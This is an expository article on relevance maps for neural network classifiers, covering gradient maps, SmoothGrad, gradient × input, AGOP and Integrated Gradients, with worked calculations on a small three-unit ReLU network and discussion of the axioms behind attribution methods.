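# Relevance maps for neural network classifiers and the main families of methods that produce them

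## What a relevance map is

A relevance map is a list of numbers, one for each part of an input, meant to express how much each part mattered to a classifier's decision on that input. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a text or the measurements in a patient's record. Researchers draw such maps to find out why a neural network gave the answer it gave. The literature also calls them saliency maps, heatmaps, sensitivity maps and attribution maps. (In computer vision "saliency map" has a second meaning, a map of where people's eyes go first. That is a different subject.)

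A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one score for each class, such as "gazelle" or "dog". The raw number that a network computes for a class is called the class score, or logit, and is written f(x) for the input x. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the input has d features, a relevance map has d entries, called relevance scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for computing such maps, write the whole list of scores as φ(f, x), which shows that it depends on the function as well as on the input.

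A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 features, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. That is too many numbers to read as a list, so their relevance is usually shown as a second picture of the same size, in which brightness or colour stands for relevance. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows one for a photograph of a gazelle. It is noisy, and its bright pixels only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. Methods also differ a good deal. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) prints nine maps of one photograph, all for the class "dog", some from methods that score individual pixels and some from methods that can only mark broad regions.

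Maps of text are easier to understand. Suppose a classifier of film reviews is given "Dull plot, superb cast". A map for the class "favourable" might give dull −1.2, plot 0, superb +2.0 and cast +0.3 (invented numbers). In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) computed maps like this for internet newsgroup posts and printed them with supporting words in red and opposing words in blue. Their network received each word as 300 numbers, so the method produced 300 relevance scores per word, which they added up to get a single score for each word.

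### What to fix before reading one

A relevance map is specific to one model, one input and one class. Arras and colleagues compared a neural network with a linear classifier that used weighted word counts. On a post from the space newsgroup, the linear classifier's map for the class "medicine" gave large scores to "the", "is" and "of", and marked "sickness", "mental" and "distress" as evidence against medicine. The network's map for the same post was sparser and concentrated on words with some meaning. Neither map explains how the other classifier works, even though both classifiers sorted about 80% of the test posts correctly.

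The map also changes with the class it is computed for. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, examines a handwritten 3 that a network misclassified as a 2. The top and left strokes count in favour of the class in the maps for "2", while the left stroke counts against it in the maps for "3". Together, the maps suggest that the network gave the left stroke too much weight, though Alber notes that this reading assumes the maps are meaningful.

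The map also depends on whether it explains a logit or a probability. Take a two-class network with a logit of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The softmax raises e to each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. Suppose a bright background adds 5 to both logits. They become 7 and 6, but the probabilities stay the same because the common factor e⁵ cancels. The background should therefore get a large score in a map that explains the cat logit, and a score of zero in one that explains the cat probability.

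In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) work out the general case. Adding the same quantity t(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities and their slopes unchanged but shifts the slope of each logit by the slope of t. Two training runs could therefore produce networks with the same probabilities around a given input but very different logit maps. They generally favour probabilities, but the slope of a probability shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the slope contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. They suggest logits for methods affected by this, such as Grad-CAM, which works on a late layer of the network. For Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along a path of inputs, they expect probabilities to give more robust maps.

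*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite result. Relatives of Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, methods that integrate along a path did better with logits, and plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two. The algebra is clear, but which output to use in practice is not. Below, f(x) is the logit, as in Sarpong and Commey.

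### Sensitivity, contribution and sufficiency

Someone who asks which features mattered may have at least three questions in mind.

- **Sensitivity:** how would the score react if a feature changed a little?
- **Contribution:** how does the score divide among the features?
- **Sufficiency:** which features would be enough, on their own, to keep the score where it is?

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the first two with an example about money. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

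C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The sensitivities are the slopes, 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar returns more in the second investment, whatever x₁ and x₂ are. If x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the model predicts $115,000, of which the first investment contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. The first investment therefore has the larger contribution despite its lower sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", which can be confusing because "global" elsewhere refers to explanations of a model over a whole dataset.

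The gradient of a score is the set of its slopes, one per feature. A large gradient at a pixel means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, but the pixel may still have contributed very little to the current score. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", a natural phrase that blurs the distinction between sensitivity and contribution. Arras and colleagues explain the difference using a photograph of a car. Sensitivity is about what makes it "more or less a car", and contribution is about what makes it "a car at all".

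In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. In other models there is often no single way to divide the score among the features, because the division depends on which input is used for comparison, called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), where f = 1. If the baseline is (0, 0), the natural division is half each, because changing either feature alone leaves f at 0. If the baseline is (1, 0), x₂ gets everything, because it is the only feature that differs. Both maps are correct relative to their baselines.

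The answer to a sufficiency question is a set of features. Sarpong and Commey write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. One way to compute v(S) is to draw the missing features from some reference distribution and average the results. The question is then how small S can be while v(S) stays close to f(x). With the two investments, and zero standing for "absent", the first alone keeps $105,000 of the $115,000, about 91%. Whether that suffices depends on how much loss one is willing to accept. Several different sets may also pass the same test, and a single map can then show only one of them or a blend.

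### Signs, channels and colours

A signed map has positive and negative scores, while an unsigned map has only magnitudes. The meaning of a negative score depends on what the map measures. In a map of contributions, it marks a feature that lowers the class score. Ancona and colleagues describe the usual display as red for positive and blue for negative. In a gradient map, a negative score means that raising the feature's value would lower the class score. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients because brightening its pixels would make it harder to see, while a white ball on a dark background has positive gradients, even though the pixels are evidence for "ball" in both images.

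Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values of the gradient gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white, the sign is informative, and a positive gradient is evidence for the class. *A matter of attitude* (2023) argues that absolute values lose information even on photographs. It proposes two maps, one showing the pixels that would raise the predicted class's score if brightened and the other showing those that would raise it if darkened.

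In a colour image, each pixel has three relevance scores, which must be combined into one for the map. Alber reports that programs typically take the sum or a norm (a measure of overall size that ignores signs). Take a pixel whose gradient is +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue. The sum is 0, so the pixel vanishes from the map, but the Euclidean norm is about 4.2, so the pixel may be among the brightest. Both results are valid, because the classifier's score doesn't react if all three channels rise by the same amount but reacts strongly if the pixel turns redder.

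To display the map, someone has to assign colours to the scores. Smilkov and colleagues note that a few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest. If the colour scale stretches to fit those pixels, the map may look almost entirely black, so they cap the values at the 99th percentile. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) describes a more general method that sets a lower limit p₀ and an upper limit p₁. Scores at or below p₀ get the bottom colour, scores above p₁ get the top colour, and the scale runs evenly in between. With limits of 0.2 and 0.6, a score of 0.4 falls halfway along the scale. If the lower limit is raised to 0.5, the same score gets the bottom colour, so the map can look different even when the classifier and the method that produced the scores are unchanged.

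When each map is scaled to its own maximum, colours can't be compared reliably between maps. Arras and colleagues set the opacity of each word relative to the largest absolute score in its document, so a deep red word in one document may have a smaller score than a pale one in another. The palette also matters. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) lists two drawbacks of the popular "jet" palette, which runs from red through green to blue: its colours interfere with those of the photograph underneath, and the unimportant regions stay visible and draw the eye. The study tried blurring the unimportant regions instead.

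Numerical comparisons of maps also depend on these choices. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports rank correlations between maps both with and without taking absolute values, because two maps can rank the pixels similarly by magnitude but give them different signs.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with three inputs and three such units.

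h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃)
f = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5·h₃

The forward pass computes f from the inputs upwards. For the input (1, 2, 1), the units give h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2 and h₃ = 1, so f = 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The backward pass runs from the output to the inputs and produces the gradient. It is easiest to follow at a different input, (0.2, 0.3, 1), where x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, so h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0 (its sum is −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero) and h₃ = 1. The pass starts with the slopes of f with respect to the three units, which are 1, −1 and 0.5. As *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) explains, the backward pass sets the number at a ReLU to zero if the input to that ReLU was negative on the forward pass. A ReLU with a positive input leaves the number unchanged, so 1, −1, 0.5 becomes 1, 0, 0.5. Finally, the pass multiplies these numbers by the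 connecting weights, which are all 1 here, and adds up the results at each input. Both x₁ and x₂ feed h₁ and h₂, so each gets 1 + 0 = 1, while x₃ gets 0.5. The gradient is (1, 1, 0.5). A single backward pass computes the slopes for all the features, whether there are three or 150,528.

Back at (1, 2, 1), the network is in a different state. Once x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, the unit h₂ switches on and cancels any further rise in h₁. For non-negative inputs the whole network therefore reduces to

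f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃

and at (1, 2, 1) the first term is full, with 2 to spare. This is saturation: a feature has already had its full effect, so small changes to it no longer move the score. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) calls it a central obstacle to understanding nonlinear networks, since the output can depend crucially on an input while the gradient for that input is close to zero. It need not be exotic. A photograph of a dog may contain two ears, either of which would have been enough.

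Methods for making maps fall into three families. Gradient methods build the map from derivatives of the class score, taken at the input itself or at several inputs. Propagation methods distribute the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, under a rule that replaces the ordinary derivative. Perturbation methods remove or alter features, rerun the classifier and record how the score changes. Other groupings are possible. Ancona and colleagues group gradient and propagation methods together because both work backwards through the network, while Alber groups gradient and perturbation methods together because both need only repeated calls to the model or its gradient.

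In a relevance map for f = 1.5 at (1, 2, 1), the third feature seems easy to score, because it adds 0.5 and interacts with nothing. The other 1.0 is harder to divide between x₁ and x₂. Removing either one alone leaves f at 1.5, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. One could give x₁ and x₂ half each, because the formula treats them alike, or give x₂ twice as much as x₁, because its value is twice as large. One could also give both zero, because removing either one alone doesn't change f, or give the full 1.0 to just one of them, because one is enough to produce it.

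## The gradient map

The simplest relevance map assigns each feature the slope of the class score with respect to that feature. It comes from sensitivity analysis, which measures how a model's output responds to small changes in its inputs. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, trace its use on classifiers to papers from 2009 and 2010. Most later work starts from the version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who note that Baehrens and colleagues had already applied a similar technique to Bayesian classifiers.

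Simonyan and colleagues reason from a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. There the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but near any particular photograph x₀ a linear function approximates it:

f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient of f at x₀

This is the first-order Taylor expansion. The gradient plays the part of the weights, though only for inputs close to x₀. For a grey picture the relevance score of pixel i is |wᵢ|. A colour pixel has three slopes, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest:

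Mᵢ = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

Computing the whole map takes one backward pass. Each published map is the average of ten such passes, run on cropped and reflected versions of the same photograph.

They also entered the method in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where a program has to draw a box around the object it names. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs with class labels but no boxes. To get a box, they took the pixels above the 95th percentile of the map as samples of the object's colours, and those below the 30th percentile as samples of the background's. A segmentation algorithm used these colours to sort all the pixels into object and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected region of object pixels. They needed the colour step because the map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face.

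With five guesses per photograph, the method failed on 46.4% of the test set. The winning entry failed on 29.9%, and the team's own entry from the previous year, which was trained on bounding boxes, failed on 50.0%. This was a good result for a network that was not trained to locate objects. It is weaker evidence that the maps explain the classifier's decisions, because colour segmentation helped locate the objects, and a map can highlight an object without showing what the classifier used.

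### The map of the small network

At (1, 2, 1) all three hidden units of the small network are on, so the backward pass leaves its starting values of 1, −1 and 0.5 unchanged. Both x₁ and x₂ feed h₁ and h₂, so each gets 1 − 1 = 0, while x₃ gets 0.5. The gradient map is (0, 0, 0.5).

The map correctly describes sensitivity, because the first term is saturated. But it is a badly incomplete account of where the score of 1.5 came from, because it assigns zero to the two features that together contribute 1.0 of it.

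Gradient × input is an attempt to turn slopes into contributions by multiplying each signed slope by the feature's value. Ancona and colleagues report that its inventors first proposed it to make maps sharper. It is exact in a linear model without a constant, because the slopes are the weights and the products add up to f. With a constant b, the products add up to f − b, because b does not multiply any feature.

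A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so the same sum can be checked there:

| Input | f | Gradient | Gradient × input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, 1) | 1.0 | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 1.5 | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

At (0.2, 0.3, 1) the unit h₂ is off, no constant enters the calculation, and gradient × input accounts for the whole score. At (1, 2, 1) the unit is on, and the network computes

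f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5·x₃ = 1 + 0.5·x₃

The missing 1.0 is now in the constant. Multiplying the slope by the input can't recover it, because any value times a slope of zero is zero. Integrated Gradients, the subject of the next section, addresses this by averaging slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

The multiplication also makes the map depend on which value is encoded as zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the ball can never appear in the map, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tested this on MNIST digits, with one network that takes pixels from 0 to 1 and another that takes the same pixels shifted to between −1 and 0 and corrects for the shift internally. The two networks give identical outputs and identical plain gradient maps, but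 their gradient × input maps differ. Similarly, in the small network, if x₃ is recorded as x₃ − 1 and h₃ adds the 1 back, the third input becomes 0 and its score drops from 0.5 to 0, although the network's output is unchanged. Gradient × input therefore implicitly uses zero as a baseline, even when zero doesn't mean that a feature is absent.

### Why the maps look noisy

For a deep image classifier, the gradient map is usually a scatter of bright dots, denser around the object but present everywhere. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels may matter to the network, but suspect that the slopes fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, so their values for any one image mean little. They took a photograph, added noise too faint to see, and followed the slopes at a single pixel along the straight line between the two versions. The slopes changed significantly along the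 way, even though the network classified every image on the line correctly.

The kinks in ReLU networks make this plausible. In the small network, the slope for x₁ drops from 1 to 0 as x₁ + x₂ rises past 1. A deep network has many such kinks, and a small change in the input may cross several.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) hypothesize instead that noise arises when irrelevant features pass through ReLUs. To address this, they threshold the backward pass at each layer. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is still uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

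Smilkov and colleagues' own remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Here ∇f is the gradient and each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 random photographs and found the maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They judged this by eye because nobody has the correct map of a photograph to compare with.

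The average does have an exact meaning. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, with enough copies, it equals the gradient of a blurred version of f, in which the score at each point is the Gaussian-weighted average of the scores around it. SmoothGrad is therefore the plain gradient map of a different, smoother function. (This holds for signed slopes. Taking absolute values before averaging breaks it.)

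Seo and colleagues dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. They expand the average as a series and get the plain gradient plus terms with higher derivatives and powers of σ. In one dimension it begins

f′(x) + (σ²/2)·f‴(x) + …

The disagreement seems to be mostly about wording, since this series is the term-by-term expansion of a Gaussian blur of f′. The expansion also requires f to have higher derivatives, so for a ReLU network it describes a smooth approximation of the network.

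SmoothGrad can correct for saturation only when the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input into the unsaturated region. Suppose the inputs to the small network run from 0 to 2 and σ is 0.3, or 15% of the range. At (0.5, 0.6, 1), the sum x₁ + x₂ is 1.1, just over the ceiling, and the plain gradient is (0, 0, 0.5). About 40% of the noisy copies have a sum between 0 and 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives roughly (0.4, 0.4, 0.5). At (1, 2, 1), the sum is 3, so practically no copy falls below the ceiling and the map stays at (0, 0, 0.5).

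The noise can also push values outside the valid range, for example by making pixels darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that this happens in many noisy copies, and estimates that the out-of-range values add noise of their own, in a proportion as high as 12.6%.

### Changing the training, or averaging over the data

Training the network differently can also produce cleaner maps. Each step of adversarial training searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) compared SmoothGrad maps from networks with and without this training on three image collections. They chose SmoothGrad partly because plain and smoothed gradients had passed the weight-randomisation test covered later. The adversarially trained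 networks gave much sparser maps that followed the outlines of objects.

Zhang and Zhu restyled photographs from the Caltech-256 collection to change the textures but keep the shapes. The standard network still recognized 16.8% of the images it had classified correctly before, and the most heavily trained adversarial network recognized 19.8%. A standard network left undertrained to match the lower accuracy of the adversarial ones managed only 9.8%. The clean outlines therefore probably reflect a real shift towards shape in what the adversarial networks learned. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 83.3% to 66.4%.

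Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured the sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised the index for gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, while accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 70.8%. The maps also became less stable relative to the logits, meaning that they could change a good deal while the logits barely changed. Blurring an early layer during training recovered more than half of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

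Retraining a network to get a cleaner map doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use, because the new map describes the retrained network, not the original.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, leaves the network alone and brings in gradients from the training data. AGOP stands for average gradient outer product. The outer product of a gradient with itself is a table of every slope multiplied by every other slope, and AGOP is the average of these tables over the training set. For a photograph with 150,528 features the table would have about 23 billion entries, so Katakam keeps only the diagonal, which holds the average squared slope of each feature:

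Dⱼ = average over training inputs of (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

AGOP-Global uses D itself as the map, so every input gets the same map. AGOP-Weighted multiplies the size of each slope at the current input by √(Dⱼ / max D), which dims pixels that rarely matter for other inputs.

Suppose half of the small network's training inputs lie below the ceiling, with gradient (1, 1, 0.5), and half above it, with gradient (0, 0, 0.5). Then D is (0.5, 0.5, 0.25). AGOP-Global gives x₁ and x₂ the credit that the plain gradient does not, but it would do so even for an input where both are 0. AGOP-Weighted at (1, 2, 1) gives about (0, 0, 0.35), because the weights can shrink a slope but can't make a zero slope nonzero.

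Katakam tested the maps on 8 × 8 pictures in which a four-pixel shape determines the class, and on CLEVR-XAI, a set of rendered scenes with known object outlines. The score is the number of pixels that are in both the map's marked region and the true region, divided by the number in either, so a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Random map | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | AGOP-Weighted | AGOP-Global |
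|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape added to background | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.181 | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.235 |
| Shape multiplied into background | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.165 | 0.048 | 0.204 | 0.337 |
| Shape moved and rotated | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.540 | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| CLEVR-XAI scenes | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.109 | 0.129 | 0.149 |

The AGOP maps perform best when the shape stays in the same place. When its position varies, AGOP-Global blurs across all the positions and does little better than a random map. Every method failed on a further task in which the class depended on a combination of pixel values (an XOR).

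On CLEVR-XAI, SmoothGrad did best, AGOP-Weighted only equalled a random map, and Integrated Gradients scored below one. AGOP-Weighted's 18% lead over Integrated Gradients is therefore weak support for Katakam's conclusion that the gains carry over to those scenes. On this evidence, AGOP-Weighted is an improvement that takes little extra computation for data in which position carries meaning, such as aligned scans or the columns of a table, but there is little reason to prefer it for ordinary photographs.

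### Slopes that the prediction doesn't need

Adding any function g(x) to every logit changes the logit maps but not the probabilities, as with the bright background in the earlier example. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit may be uninformative about how the network distinguishes classes. Suppose the small network's f is the logit for "cat" and the logit for "dog" is always 0. Adding 5·x₁ to both changes the cat map from (0, 0, 0.5) to (5, 0, 0.5), so x₁ now dominates the map, although its effect on the choice between cat and dog is unchanged.

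*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this on VGG19, a standard image network. A slight modification to the network does not change its final outputs, but it makes the logit heatmap tend to mark the upper left corner of the picture, whatever the class.

The usual reply is to differentiate something in which g cancels, such as the difference between the cat and dog logits, whose gradient is still (0, 0, 0.5). The gradient of the cat probability is a multiple of this one. At f = 1.5, the probability is 82% and its gradient is about (0, 0, 0.07). Another reasonable reply is that the modified VGG19 computes different logits, and a map of a logit should change when the logit does. The demonstration proves that a large shared part can exist, but not how large it is after ordinary training.

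If logit gradients could be anything, it is puzzling that they look like objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an unintended model of what its classes look like. They treat e raised to the cat logit as a measure of how typical an image is of cats. The gradient then points towards images more typical of cats, and it will look like a cat if the measure is roughly right. To test this, they trained networks with an extra loss term that pulls the measure towards the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, and worsening the match had the opposite effect. The extra term also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit map may highlight fur because cats have fur, even when fur doesn't help tell a cat from a dog.

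### Curvature and fragile maps

The gradient can also change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) show for six methods, including the plain gradient, that imperceptible changes to a photograph can drastically alter its map while the network's output stays nearly constant. They attribute this to the curvature of the network's function. Where the function bends sharply, its gradient changes a lot over a short distance, even if its value does not.

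Bhusal and colleagues work this out for a model with a single unit, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth nonlinear function. Moving from x to x′ changes the gradient map by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ measures how sharply H bends and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A ReLU has no bend except at its kink, where the bend is infinitely sharp, so no such limit applies. In the small network, a step from (0.49, 0.5, 1) to (0.51, 0.5, 1) raises f by 0.01, from 1.49 to 1.50, and turns the map from (1, 1, 0.5) into (0, 0, 0.5).

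Smoothing reduces the problem. With σ = 0.3, the SmoothGrad scores of x₁ and x₂ only slip from about 0.50 to 0.48 over the same step. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that a SmoothGrad map can change only at a limited rate as the input moves, and the limit tightens as σ grows. Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect more cheaply by replacing each ReLU, for the explanation only, with a rounded version called softplus:

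softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β gives a rounder corner, and their bound on how much the map can change is proportional to β. They find that a β of around 1 works well in practice. Computing the map this way takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically uses 10 to 50 samples. The method also restored the original maps of altered photographs.

A stable map isn't necessarily more accurate. Just above the ceiling, a slope of zero correctly describes the effect of a tiny change, while the smoothed score of 0.48 describes the effect of changes of about 0.3. Because σ or β determines the size of change a smoothed map describes, anyone who presents one should report the value used.

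### What the method assumes

Gradient maps need a model with useful slopes. A decision tree has none, because its output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them. Computing a gradient map also requires access to the network's weights for the backward pass. With only the outputs, one could estimate each slope by changing one feature at a time, but for a colour photograph with 150,528 features, this would take one extra run per feature instead of a single backward pass.

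The assumption that causes the most trouble is that small changes are the ones that matter. Going by the gradient at (1, 2, 1), setting x₁ and x₂ to zero would leave the score at 1.5, but the score actually falls to 0.5.

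## Integrated Gradients

At (1, 2, 1), the gradient map of the small network assigns zero relevance to x₁ and x₂, although the output's slope with respect to each is 1 at smaller inputs. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recovers the missing relevance by also including the slopes at those smaller inputs.

Their own example is a network of one unit, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 and stays flat once x passes 1, so its slope at x = 2 is zero. Their method starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies each feature's average slope by the change in that feature:

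IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-unit network, the slope is 1 for half of the path from x = 0 to x = 2 and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 1/2 and x changes by 2, so x gets a score of 1/2 × 2 = 1.

For the small network, take the baseline (0, 0, 0), where f = 0. The line to (1, 2, 1) consists of the points (α, 2α, α), so x₁ + x₂ equals 3α and reaches the ceiling of 1 at α = 1/3. The slopes for x₁ and x₂ are therefore 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that.

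| Feature | Change | Average slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The map (1/3, 2/3, 1/2) sums to 1.5, which is the whole of f.

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)·(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′), and using more steps if they don't. In the small network, 20 steps give scores of (0.30, 0.60, 0.50), whose total of 1.4 is 7% too low. With 100 steps the total is 1.49. Passing the check means that the sum approximates the integral well, but it isn't evidence that the baseline was a good choice, because the scores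 add up for any baseline.

Since the scores add up, one can also total them over groups of features. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of a drug-screening network's score and all other pairs contributed −3%. They found a flaw in the architecture of a related network after noticing that it gave identical scores to atoms with quite different neighbours.

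### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could distinguish flaws in a map from flaws in the model or from the effects of altering the data. They argued instead from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have.

- **Completeness:** the relevance scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and f differs between them, that feature gets a nonzero score. A companion axiom, "dummy", gives zero to any feature that f doesn't depend on.
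- **Implementation invariance:** two networks with the same output for every input get the same map, whatever their weights and layers.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

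Plain gradients violate sensitivity, as in the one-unit network. Integrated Gradients satisfies all five properties. Completeness, for example, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the rate at which f changes along the path gives the total change in f.

Implementation invariance means that networks computing the same function get the same map. For example, replacing h₁ − h₂ in the small network with 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) does not change its value for non-negative inputs. The slopes are also unchanged, so Integrated Gradients gives both networks the same map. Methods that pass relevance back layer by layer, such as DeepLIFT, can give two equivalent networks different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, since training may arrive at different weights for the same function. That seems right for someone who wants to know how the output depends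 on the input, but it is less obvious for someone studying how one particular network does its computation.

### Cost sharing and the uniqueness claims

Integrated Gradients is the same rule as the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974, which comes from economics and divides the cost of a joint project among participants when the total is a function of their demands. The Aumann–Shapley rule charges each participant the average marginal cost of their demand as all demands grow in proportion from zero. In Integrated Gradients, features take the place of participants, and the baseline takes the place of zero demand.

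Sundararajan and colleagues took a theorem about path methods from this literature. These methods add up gradients along a path, straight or not, from the baseline to the input. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. Neither claim is true as stated.

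Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, found the gap in the claim about path methods. The economic theorem concerns costs that never fall when demand rises, and shares that are never negative. A class score can fall as well as rise, so relevance scores must be allowed to be negative. Allowing this also admits methods that the theorem excluded, such as one whose path overshoots a feature's final value and comes back. They repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers f, no feature may get a negative score. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature.

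The symmetry claim fails for a different reason, which Lerma and Lucas (2021) identified in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. The axiom applies only when the two features have equal values, so a path may curve when the values differ. For x₁ and x₂ in the small network, the formula in their counterexample gives the path (t², t² + t), with t running from 0 to 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 at t = 1/2, when x₁ is 1/4 and x₂ is 3/4. The map is then (1/4, 3/4, 1/2), which also sums to 1.5 and breaks none of the five axioms. Lerma and Lucas call the example artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight path, but it shows that the five axioms don't determine how to divide the 1.0 between x₁ and x₂.

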